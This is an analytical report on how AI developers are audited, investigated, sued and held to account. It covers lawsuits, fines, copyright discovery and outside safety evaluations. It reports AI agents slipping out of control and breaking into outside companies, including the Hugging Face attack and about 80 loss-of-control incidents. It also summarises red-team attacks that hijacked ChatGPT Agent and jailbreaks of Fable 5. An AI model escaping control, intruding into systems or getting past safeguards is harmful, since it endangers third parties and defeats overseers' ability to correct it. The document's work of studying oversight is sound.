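On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on how the companies would govern advanced AI. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding.

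The accord does not specify how an external review should work, so the companies can decide what the auditor may examine, how long the review lasts and who reads the report. A company that hired an accounting firm to spend a week reading its policies could say it had complied. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it.

Two weeks earlier, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The pilots at OpenAI support that argument, since their scope was limited to what OpenAI agreed to.

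A public promise can still have legal consequences. US consumer law bans deceptive claims, so a company that falsely told customers it had an external auditor could face a lawsuit, though someone would first have to discover that the claim was false.

### Investigations after something goes wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban nationally. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry does not mean any of them broke the law. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can go to court if a company refuses. It generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so it may for a long time be the only outsider that learns anything from the inquiry.

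California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has moved faster. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November, 48 days after the subpoena.

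California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but not that it broke the law. Its spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

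The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If the state's account is accurate, its investigation revealed information that had not come out in months of voluntary disclosure.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opens a website it was told to avoid and one that breaks into another company could both count as a loss of control, and the total does not separate them. Nobody outside the investigation can yet check the total.

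The state also complains that the subpoena produced very little. It alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it could not establish the scale of the problem because of unanswered questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

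If the state's account is right, the investigators from METR and Redwood, who had no legal powers, saw far more of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack than the state did. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. A company may well share more with people who can't fine it. But the investigators had to accept limits on the period and questions they covered. The state can ask about every incident and have a judge decide whether OpenAI has to answer.

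### Where the fines could outweigh the gain

A fine deters hiding only if its amount multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from hiding. In the earlier example, a yearly audit has a 40% detection rate and the reporting and action steps each have even odds, so the developer has a 10% chance of paying. The table compares the maximum fines at a 10% and a 50% chance of paying, for a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion.

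| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at a 10% chance | Largest gain deterred at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |

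If a developer gains $10 million by hiding a failed test, a 10% chance of having to pay either the EU fine or a year of the FRONTIER Act's daily fines would be enough to deter it. If reporting the failure would delay a release by 10 days and cost $100 million in sales, only the EU fine would be enough at the same 10% chance. Neither of the two state fines for a single violation would deter the developer in either case, even if it were certain to pay.

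These are maximums, however. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, and at a quarter of the maximum, the EU fine would deter a gain of only $30 million if the chance of being fined were 10%. The FRONTIER Act's fine grows with time, so it is much weaker against short delays. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for 29 days before it told Australia. Even if each of those days had counted as a violation, the maximum fine would have been $29 million.

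Getting findings to regulators can matter as much as the size of the fine. If every finding in the example reached the regulator, the chance of paying a fine would double to 20%, and each deterred gain in the second-to-last column would also double. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the opposite problem. They don't provide for an auditor, so they depend on honest reports, whistleblowers and incidents too public to hide.

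The penalty in California's suit against OpenAI depends mostly on how the court counts violations. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. If it counted a million customers who saw misleading statements, they would owe $5 billion. Courts have discretion over how to count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted well over 100,000 violations. The allegation that OpenAI misled people could therefore cost it far more than the loss-of-control incidents.

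The state has also asked for any profits from the alleged practices and for an order to stop them. If a court order delayed a model earning $300 million a month, OpenAI would lose as much in four months as the maximum EU fine in the table.

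## What court-ordered inspection did for authors and publishers

Like state investigators, authors and publishers can demand a developer's records. When they sue for copyright infringement, they can ask a court to make the developer hand over evidence, as they have done with Anthropic and OpenAI. Their cases provide some of the best evidence so far of how much compulsory access helps the less-informed side.

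### What a rights holder cannot find out alone

A publisher negotiating a licence usually can't tell whether the developer has already trained a model on its books, how many times the model trained on them, or how much the books improved it. Testing the chatbot rarely answers these questions. A model may reproduce a passage because it trained on the book or because hundreds of websites quote the passage, and a model that can't reproduce a book may still have learned from it.

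The developer can usually answer the first two questions by searching its own data, if it has kept good records. To find out what a catalogue added, it would have to train one model with the catalogue and another without it, which is expensive. The effect of a single book would probably be too small to measure.

### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, send it written questions, and question witnesses under oath. A judge settles disputes about what is relevant and whether a request is worth the cost, and can punish a party that hides or destroys evidence. A developer can't withdraw from discovery as it can from a voluntary audit. However, the rights holder must first sue and present enough facts to make its claim plausible.

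Training data is too large and too valuable for a developer to send over. In a case that authors brought in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts would examine OpenAI's data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not bring recording devices or copy the data. For the news publishers suing in New York, OpenAI set up virtual machines, separate computing environments where the publishers' experts could run their own searches.

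The experts' results depend on the computing power and search tools they get. The data may contain an article without its headline, author or web address, so an expert often has to search for long runs of matching words across billions of documents. If the developer limits the number of searches or the processing time, the experts may find only some of the copies.

A protective order typically allows only outside lawyers and approved experts to see the most sensitive evidence, and to use it only for that case. A publisher's own executives may therefore never see the proof that a developer used their articles, and can't use it in licence talks with another company.

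The news publishers also lost work during their inspection, which could happen to any auditor using a developer's machines. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased their programs and results from one of the virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the file names and folders, so the publishers had to redo a lot of the work. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers had requested.

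### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Discovery showed that the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, mainly Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought and scanned printed books.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. He also allowed the scanning of books Anthropic had bought. But he held that the company had violated authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

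The two sides agreed that August to settle for $1.5 billion, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works by April. After lawyers' fees and expected costs, about $2,855 per work is left, which authors often have to share with their publishers. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

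Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files. The settlement does not give it a licence, and authors can still sue over what its models produce and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

The $1.5 billion settlement resulted from where Anthropic got its copies of the books, which the authors could prove because discovery covered the company's downloads as well as its training data. Fortune (2026) describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is true, an auditor who checked only those models' training data would have missed the pirated library. Finding the books there would also have helped the authors little once the judge had ruled that training on them was fair use.

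### What the evidence was worth without the law behind it

The authors needed statutory damages as well as the evidence to get this settlement. US copyright law lets the owner of a work registered in time claim these damages, a fixed sum per work, without proving any loss. The table shows the total for the works in the settlement at different sums per work.

| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works |
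|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

Even a 2% chance of paying the maximum would have had an expected cost to Anthropic about equal to the settlement. Without statutory damages, the authors would have had to prove their losses or Anthropic's profits from the piracy. If a court had valued each infringement at $20, the price of a book, the total would have been under $10 million.

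The authors also needed class certification, the decision that let three of them sue on behalf of all the others. Their lawyers had spent or expected to spend about 34,000 hours on the case, worth $27 million at their normal rates. An author suing alone over one book could have won at most $150,000, even with perfect evidence. The lawyers' fee comes to about $210 for each work in the settlement.

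Anthropic's settlement excludes books that lacked a standard book number (an ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent) or whose owners did not register them with the US Copyright Office in time. The company's records could show just as clearly that it had downloaded those books, but their owners got nothing from the settlement. They can still sue, though few will find it worthwhile without statutory damages.

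The evidence still made the claim much larger. According to the court's order, the authors' lawyers enlarged the class through discovery that "uncovered the full scope of the misconduct alleged". The data from the pirate libraries also helped them match files to registered books. Alsup wrote that both sides were "reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts" when they settled. We can't say what share of the $1.5 billion came from the evidence, because the claim would have been worth very little if the evidence, the statutory damages or the class had been missing.

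Anthropic was appealing class certification when it settled, which helps explain why the authors accepted so much less than the maximum. If the appeal had succeeded, most of them could not have afforded to sue individually.

The June 2025 ruling also weakened authors' position in future licence negotiations. If a developer can lawfully buy a $20 book, scan it and train on it, it has little reason to pay much more for permission alone. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so developers can't yet count on it everywhere.

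### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other news publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as well as the training data, because the logs could show how often it reproduced articles and whether people used it instead of reading the news.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims that ChatGPT's answers copied their work.

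OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this and upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that the court relied on three protections for users. The court had reduced the request from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the conversations. Wang found that conversations without any of the publishers' content could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things a newspaper doesn't offer, for example, the publishers need ordinary conversations to check that claim and, like an auditor, they need a sample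 that the developer has not selected.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The 20 million conversations have so far helped OpenAI at least as much as they have helped the publishers. In a brief filed in October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in them, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, although at that rate 10 billion conversations would contain 12,000 cases. OpenAI said the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. A low rate makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT often gives readers free copies of articles, but it doesn't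 settle whether the training was lawful, which is what the publishers have asked the court to decide.

Even with a court order, outsiders may not learn what a developer is able to search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to find their content in its training data and ChatGPT's output. They said an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony contradicted what the company had told the court. If the publishers are right, they spent two years searching with worse tools than OpenAI had. OpenAI called the allegations false. In August it denied breaking an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

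The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) reports that, according to a filing unsealed in September 2026, OpenAI used more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times. The search for evidence has also turned up what staff at OpenAI and Microsoft were saying. When an OpenAI employee described a way around the Times' paywall, the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that paywalled content "should be licensed", Yeni Safak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* reports. The public knows this mainly from quotations the publishers chose for their brief. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* says the underlying documents were still sealed or redacted at the companies' request.

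None of this has yet won the publishers a judgment, and The Standard reports that the judge is not expected to rule on the main motions until 2027. The publishers are claiming damages for 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the minimum of $750 per work, that would come to $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles, whether they are registered, and whether each one counts as a separate work. If a court instead awarded damages per daily issue, and each issue held 200 articles, the minimum would be about $40 million.

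The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity, according to KIRO 7's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. That is about 28 times the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. A publisher with 1,000 registered articles could claim $750,000 at the statutory minimum, so it could not afford a lawsuit on this scale even if it were certain to win.

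### Licences signed without an inspection

Many publishers have sold licences without suing anyone. The Associated Press announced the first such deal with OpenAI in 2023. KIRO 7 reports that AI companies typically pay a fee to train on a publisher's archive or news feed.

In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal to license their books for AI training at $5,000 a book for three years, split equally between author and publisher. That is more per book than the Anthropic settlement, and it required no lawsuit. But the deal was for selected non-fiction that a buyer wanted to train on, while the settlement covers past piracy of nearly half a million books of every kind. Lawsuits were already under way in 2024, so the buyer may have been paying partly to avoid one.

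A publisher can sell future access without inspection because it knows what it is delivering, but it needs inspection to price past use or to check that the developer keeps to the terms. Suppose a developer's licence requires it to pay one cent each time its chatbot uses an article, and it reports 50 million uses instead of the actual 60 million. The publisher loses $100,000 and cannot find out unless it can have someone check the logs.

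Book contracts often let an author's accountant inspect the publisher's sales records. AI companies and publishers rarely release their full licensing contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the major ones contains a similar audit clause. A flat fee makes such a clause less necessary, but a publisher might still want to know whether the developer used its archive for models the licence doesn't cover.

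The New York case could still raise the price of these licences. In Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license content to AI companies, says the unsealed filings show Microsoft and OpenAI putting a price on content and trading it between themselves. He argues this proves a market exists, which makes it harder to claim that unpaid use does no harm. If the prices become public, they could also help other publishers, as price data helped the US hospitals. Other lawyers thought the documents were damaging but not decisive. If OpenAI wins on fair use, publishers will mainly sell things it can't easily get for free, such as fast access to new articles.

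### Training-data summaries

Laws that require developers to describe their training data are a much cheaper way to inform rights holders. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name large public datasets and list the websites from which they collected the most content, covering the top 10% of sites, or fewer for small companies. They do not have to list individual works. For models already on sale by August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

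A large newspaper could probably find its website in such a list and learn that the developer had collected its pages, but not which articles or how many. A small blog could easily fall outside the top 10%. A novelist would learn something only if the developer named a dataset known to contain the novel.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). OpenAI's summary names only broad groups, such as public material and data from partners, and xAI's is similarly general.

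xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its sources would destroy trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he still saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI "prevailing on the merits". An appeals court heard the company's arguments on 18 November and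 had not published a decision by 28 November. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

The summaries published so far would not give most rights holders enough to bargain with. The publisher in the earlier example could win 30 in a lawsuit costing 10, so its threat to sue is credible only if it thinks the chance that the developer used its books is above one in three. It puts that chance at one in four. The phrase "public internet data" in a summary would hardly change this estimate, because nearly every developer could use the same phrase. If the summary named a pirate library known to hold the publisher's books, the estimate would rise to nearly 100%, and the developer would have to make a serious offer.

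A summary that specific would also help a publisher make a claim plausible enough to reach discovery. But a developer that expects lawsuits has a strong incentive to keep its descriptions vague, and neither law provides for an independent auditor to check each summary against the data.

An auditor could give rights holders a more useful answer without publishing the data. The list of works in the Anthropic settlement lets any author check whether a title is covered. An auditor with access to a developer's download and training records could similarly tell the verified owner of a book only whether the developer had copied it and from where. This would reveal much less to rivals than a full list of sources, and a publisher with 1,000 articles could afford to use it.

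## Whether findings change what developers do

An evaluator that finds a model helping hackers usually has no legal claim of its own, whereas an author who learns that a developer copied her book can sue. The evaluator can report the problem to the developer and, if its contract allows, to the public, but the developer decides whether to fix it.

### What happened to 179 serious findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often developers act on such reports in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released on 18 November 2026. They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and from these identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

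The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse. To qualify, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using the developers' frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as based on an outsider's definition of danger, although the researchers still had to judge what each framework covered.

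Casper and his co-authors looked for a company response to each of 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86.0%).

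They also looked for any sign that policymakers had used the findings, and found it for 40 of the 211. Only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The study does not show the broader claim that developers ignore 86% of serious findings.

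### Why a missing response may not mean inaction

A developer could fix a problem and still fall into the 86%. It might retrain a filter after a private email and never mention it, or announce the new filter without crediting the evaluator. It might also need more time, since the study came out less than three months after the period it covers ended. Even a convincing public explanation of why a finding needs no fix would not count, because the definition requires a mitigation.

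Suppose developers fixed a share f of the 179 problems, and publicly credited the evaluator for a share g of those fixes. The study can observe only

f × g = 25/179, or about 14%.

If developers publicised every fix, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they publicised one in four, they fixed 56%, and if they publicised one in seven, they fixed nearly all of them. The study alone doesn't show which of these is true. The share of problems successfully fixed could also be below 14%, because a mitigation that a company documents may not work.

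Published findings also may not represent all findings. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Some problems that OpenAI fixed before a launch, and some that it left unfixed, may therefore never have appeared in a public report, and outsiders cannot tell which group is larger.

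A developer may also have a decent reason not to act on a finding. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. If a model misbehaves only in an artificial scenario, changing the model could make it less useful without making anyone safer. Outsiders could judge that argument better if the developer published it.

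To tell whether a developer ignored a finding or acted on it without saying so, a researcher would need the date the evaluator told the developer, the developer's internal record of what it decided and changed, and tests of the model before and after the change. A sample of findings would be enough. If an auditor picked 50 of the 154 unanswered findings at random and found working fixes for 30, the share fixed among all 154 would probably be between 49% and 71%.

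The researcher would also need a comparison group to show that reporting a problem caused the fix. Suppose 60% of reported problems disappear within three months, but 50% of similar problems that the evaluator has not yet reported also disappear, because newer models are safer in general. Reporting would then account for only about 10 percentage points.

### Fixes that followed outside tests

The clearest case of a finding causing a fix comes from July 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks, by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities but at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the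 time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the flaws were new and specific and the fix came so soon after the report, the report very likely prompted it. But OpenAI did not publish this account until September, so for about two months an outsider counting public responses would have found none.

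The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI for longer, testing safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, a model without some of its usual guardrails, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a version, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

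AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to product fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. It does not say how many reports led to no changes.

Because AISI tested successive versions, it could judge whether the changes worked. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack that got past the whole system would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the attack was ready. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the deep access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The law firm Burges Salmon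 summarises a similar account from Anthropic, in which AISI and CAISI attacked the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and Anthropic changed the safeguards' design and filters as a result.

GPT-5.5 is a less reassuring case. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed a problem with the model's safeguards. The company said its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified jailbreak (a way of getting past safeguards) that posed a serious cyber risk. But AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it, even though the company may well have fixed the problem.

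Outside reviewers have also changed the evidence behind a safety claim. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks and changed the final process because of their advice. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Those explanations are unusually useful because readers can check whether the company should have accepted a recommendation it rejected.

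Most of the evidence in these cases comes from the developers, which had an incentive to publicise their successes. The cases show that outside findings can lead to fixes, but not that they usually do. None shows a developer postponing a launch because of an outside finding, a step that could cost far more than retraining a filter.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

One outside finding took a model off the market, but only after the US government got involved. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon gave its findings to the US Commerce Department on 12 June and the model was offline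 within hours.

The government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. A model that earns $300 million a month, as in the earlier example, would lose about $190 million in revenue over 19 days offline.

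The order plainly caused the response, but it is less clear that the finding deserved one. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also says the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But if Anthropic is right, a fairly minor finding got a stronger response than most of the serious findings in the Belfer study, because it reached an agency that could stop the product.

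Anthropic also lacked information from the government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A developer that doesn't know what a regulator is worried about may fix the wrong problem.

Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale could help evaluators show which findings are urgent. But developers would be writing the scale used to judge their own failures, so outside evaluators should have a say in it.

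### Who can make a developer respond

In the negotiation examples, a publisher without an outside option gained nothing from knowing the developer's value. Similarly, someone who receives an audit finding needs something to withhold from the developer in order to change what the developer does.

| Who receives the finding | What they must know | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether the problem breaks the company's own limits, and what managers plan to do | Approval for a launch, a budget, an executive's job |
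| Regulator | Which version has the problem, how to reproduce it, and which rule it breaks | Permission to sell, or leniency over a fine |
| Customers | Whether the problem affects their own use, and whether a rival's product avoids it | A purchase or renewal |
| Insurers | How likely and how large a loss is, and how much a fix would reduce it | Cover, or a lower premium |
| Investors | What the problem could cost the company, compared with the fix | Money and votes |
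| Courts | Which legal duty the developer broke, and whom it harmed | A ruling in the developer's favour |
| The public | Which company is responsible and what could happen, in plain words | Subscriptions, goodwill, political support |

A board can act fastest, because it can read the unredacted report and stop a launch the same day. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for its response to findings. Serious or unresolved findings would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government body if that failed.

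The board also needs a clear rule for when to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. If a framework requires only that safeguards be "robust", managers can tell the board that a 5% failure rate is acceptable, then say the same about 8% after the next audit.

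Regulators with the legal power can act on a public finding without the developer's cooperation. Courts can also order payment, but the writers who sued Anthropic needed statutory damages as well as evidence to get their settlement. A safety finding may never lead to a payment if nobody was injured and no law was broken.

Customers can act without any new law, but most are too small to matter individually. If a hospital pays $2 million a year to a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, it provides 0.005% of that revenue. A health service that buys for 500 such hospitals provides 2.5%, enough to ask for a fix before it renews its contract. It would also need to know whether the fault affects its own patients. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies applying AI tools rarely have the information they would need from developers to test the tools where they use them.

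Insurers could give developers a financial reason to act on audit findings by basing premiums on them. If an audit shows that the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is 3% rather than 1%, the expected loss rises from $10 million to $30 million, and the insurer has to charge at least $20 million more. A developer that can remove the extra risk for $5 million will do so. Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that such insurance is hard to sell today because insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks. (Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed auditors, but the problem exists regardless of his proposal.) Even if such insurance were available, a developer rich enough to go uninsured could ignore the premium.

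Investors may want a developer to do less about an audit's findings than the public does. If a fix would delay a launch and cost the company $100 million, an investor who owns 5% of the company would lose $5 million. If the harm from not fixing the problem would fall on strangers who can't sue, the investor is better off without the fix. Liability, or the threat of losing customers, would give the investor a reason to want it.

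Public attention can also prompt other developers to look for the same problem. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield report that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and that the intrusions went undetected at the time. They add that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required disclosure. That claim is probably too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim's security team had noticed suspicious activity, but it fits Anthropic's case well.

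### A duty to answer

Aviation law addresses the lack of response that makes the Belfer figures hard to interpret. When accident investigators in the European Union issue a safety recommendation, Regulation 996/2010 requires the recipient, whether a manufacturer, an airline or a regulator, to reply within 90 days. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or is considering and how long it will take, or explain why it will do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they consider the reply adequate.

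In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, whether the department will adopt each recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and must give reasons for a refusal. Companies have no such legal duty, but the NTSB asks them to reply and keeps a public record of what each recipient has done. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and has long reported that recipients act on over 80% of them.

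Comparing that 80% with the 14% in the Belfer study would be misleading. The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named recipient and describes what it wants done, whereas an AI evaluator may only describe a problem. A recommendation can also stay open for many years before the NTSB counts it as a success. The NTSB also knows who has not replied, while Casper and his co-authors had to search for each response and could not tell whether a developer had fixed a problem privately or not at all.

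A reply still doesn't guarantee action. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended reducing the flammable vapour in aircraft tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008. The NTSB can't order anyone to act, but it can publish its disagreement with a slow or inadequate response. It also doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate the next crash, so it can criticise the airline without risking its access.

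Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Developers would publish which of an assessor's recommendations they will adopt and how, then report on their progress. At least every quarter, the assessor would report which recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. If developers had been required to respond this way to each of the 179 findings, Casper and his co-authors could have classified each finding as fixed, in progress, refused or overdue.

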